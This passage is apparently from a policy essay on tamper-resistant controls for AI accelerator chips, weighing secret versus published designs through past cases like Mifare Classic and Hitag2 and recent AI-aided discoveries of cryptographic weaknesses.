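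Neither $100 nor $5,000 would deter anyone if an unrestricted accelerator is worth $20,000 more than a restricted one. A tamper response can raise the cost by destroying chips when an attempt fails. If a share *s* of attempts succeeds and each chip is worth *V*, the average cost of one unlocked chip is:

*k* ÷ *s* + *V* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *s*

If half the attempts succeed and a chip is worth $30,000, this comes to $10,000 + $30,000 = $40,000, which is more than the chip is worth, so the attack no longer pays. The same protection hardly affects someone who wants only the design. If getting it ruined a dozen chips, as it did with the Mifare Classic, the loss would be $360,000, or $3.60 for each of the 100,000 chips.

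The real value of *k* is unknown. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost might fall with practice, because an attacker may spend months on the first chip and then train technicians or build a machine to repeat the work.

### The case for secrecy

A control's design does not have to stay secret forever. Petrie and Aarne cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that accelerators stop being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation appears. Crypto1 stayed unpublished for nearly 14 years. If a control's design stayed secret for a third as long, many of the chips it protected would already be outdated.

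The comparison with Crypto1 is too optimistic. For most of those 14 years, few people had a strong reason to look inside a transit card, but a government that cannot buy enough AI chips would have a strong reason to look inside them from the first day. Manufacturers also tend to reuse designs, as Texas Instruments did when it built parts of DST40 into DST80, so a design recovered from one generation might also work on the next. Many people would know the secret, including engineers, factory staff and officials.

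Supporters of secrecy can also argue that Kerckhoffs's principle does not fit physical protection very well. A cipher can be public because searching for a long random key is impossible in practice, but a patient attacker with good tools may get through any enclosure. Petrie and Aarne similarly describe hardware security as favouring the attacker more than cryptography does. A published plan of the sensors would help an attacker get through faster and ruin fewer chips.

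There seems to be little reason to publish the exact position of every sensor if the control would still work after someone found them. But outsiders can't tell whether it would if the mechanism is secret. Legic's secrecy hid the fact that its card had no real cryptography, and a regulator who accepted a secret mechanism on the manufacturer's word could make the same mistake as Legic's customers.

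### The case for openness

Outside reviewers can find mistakes in a design before the manufacturer has sold a million copies. Several of the flaws in access cards and car keys, such as the Mifare Classic's repeating nonces, were simple enough for a reviewer to notice early. AI-chip controls could contain similar errors. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the links between chips with AES-GCM, which is a published standard, but using a nonce twice with the same key can be enough to break its security.

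Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will examine it. A control on AI chips would probably attract more attention than a door lock, but its designers should still pay for reviews rather than rely on volunteers.

Openness matters even more for trust. A foreign customer cannot tell from the outside whether a closed location checker also copies data or can shut the chip down. The amendment's wording about kill switches would not help, because it only limits what the Act directs the Commerce Department to do. Trust would be even harder to establish for a treaty between rival states. Petrie and Aarne point out that there may be no organisation that all sides would trust to inspect their AI programmes closely. A government is unlikely to accept a processor in its data centres if only its rival knows how the processor works.

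The obvious objection is that a published design does not prove that the chip matches it. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. Public tests of such comparisons have reached only the 28 nm generation, and they destroyed the chips they examined. But the guarantee processor does not need to be as fast as the accelerator, so a manufacturer could perhaps build it with an older process that is easier to check. Petrie and Aarne offer two other options:

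- The manufacturer could use an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to inspect and whose configuration anyone can audit.
- Each accelerator could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. The drawback is that one dishonest manufacturer might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

An open guarantee processor would also sit beside a closed accelerator that could send it false data. To address this, Petrie and Aarne would make the processor the only route for data into and out of the accelerator, so that it would monitor everything that passes between chips without relying on what happens inside them.

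On balance, the designers of such a control would gain little by hiding its algorithms or firmware, and they would lose outside review and the trust of other countries. They could reasonably keep the sensor details confidential, as long as they assume in their security estimates that an attacker knows them.

### When a published algorithm fails

Publicly reviewed algorithms can still prove weak later. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

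The findings show that publishing an algorithm doesn't prove it is secure. The affected cryptography was widely used, and its weaknesses had been there from the start. But the weaknesses were in the mathematics, so keeping the algorithms secret would not have removed them, and fewer people would have been looking for them. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves argue that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

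An earlier case shows this process working as intended. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, before any production system depended on it. The company's AI model also helped find a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this, because the world is now choosing new algorithms. Green added that this holds only if AI does not defeat all the hard problems cryptography relies on.

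AI models that can find new weaknesses in well-studied algorithms weaken the case for secret ciphers. Academics needed about two years to find a practical attack on Hitag2 after the cipher became public. Such models could presumably examine a recovered cipher much faster, so its owner would have less time to react.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company can make this switch in software, but if an accelerator's signature check is built into its gates, replacing the check means replacing the chip. An attacker who could forge the manufacturer's signatures could license every affected chip without opening one. In the illustrative calculation, forging the signatures would be another cost of type *C*, shared among all *N* chips, even though the algorithm had never been secret and every chip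 had its own key.

Designers can prepare for the possibility that someone breaks the signature algorithm. Petrie and Aarne recommend that the signatures on updates resist quantum computers. A chip could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that breaking one would not be enough, but this would need a larger circuit and make checks slower. Or the designer could put the algorithm in firmware, where the manufacturer can replace it. But the chip would have to verify the replacement with the old algorithm, so the update must arrive before a practical attack exists, because after that a forged update would pass the check too.
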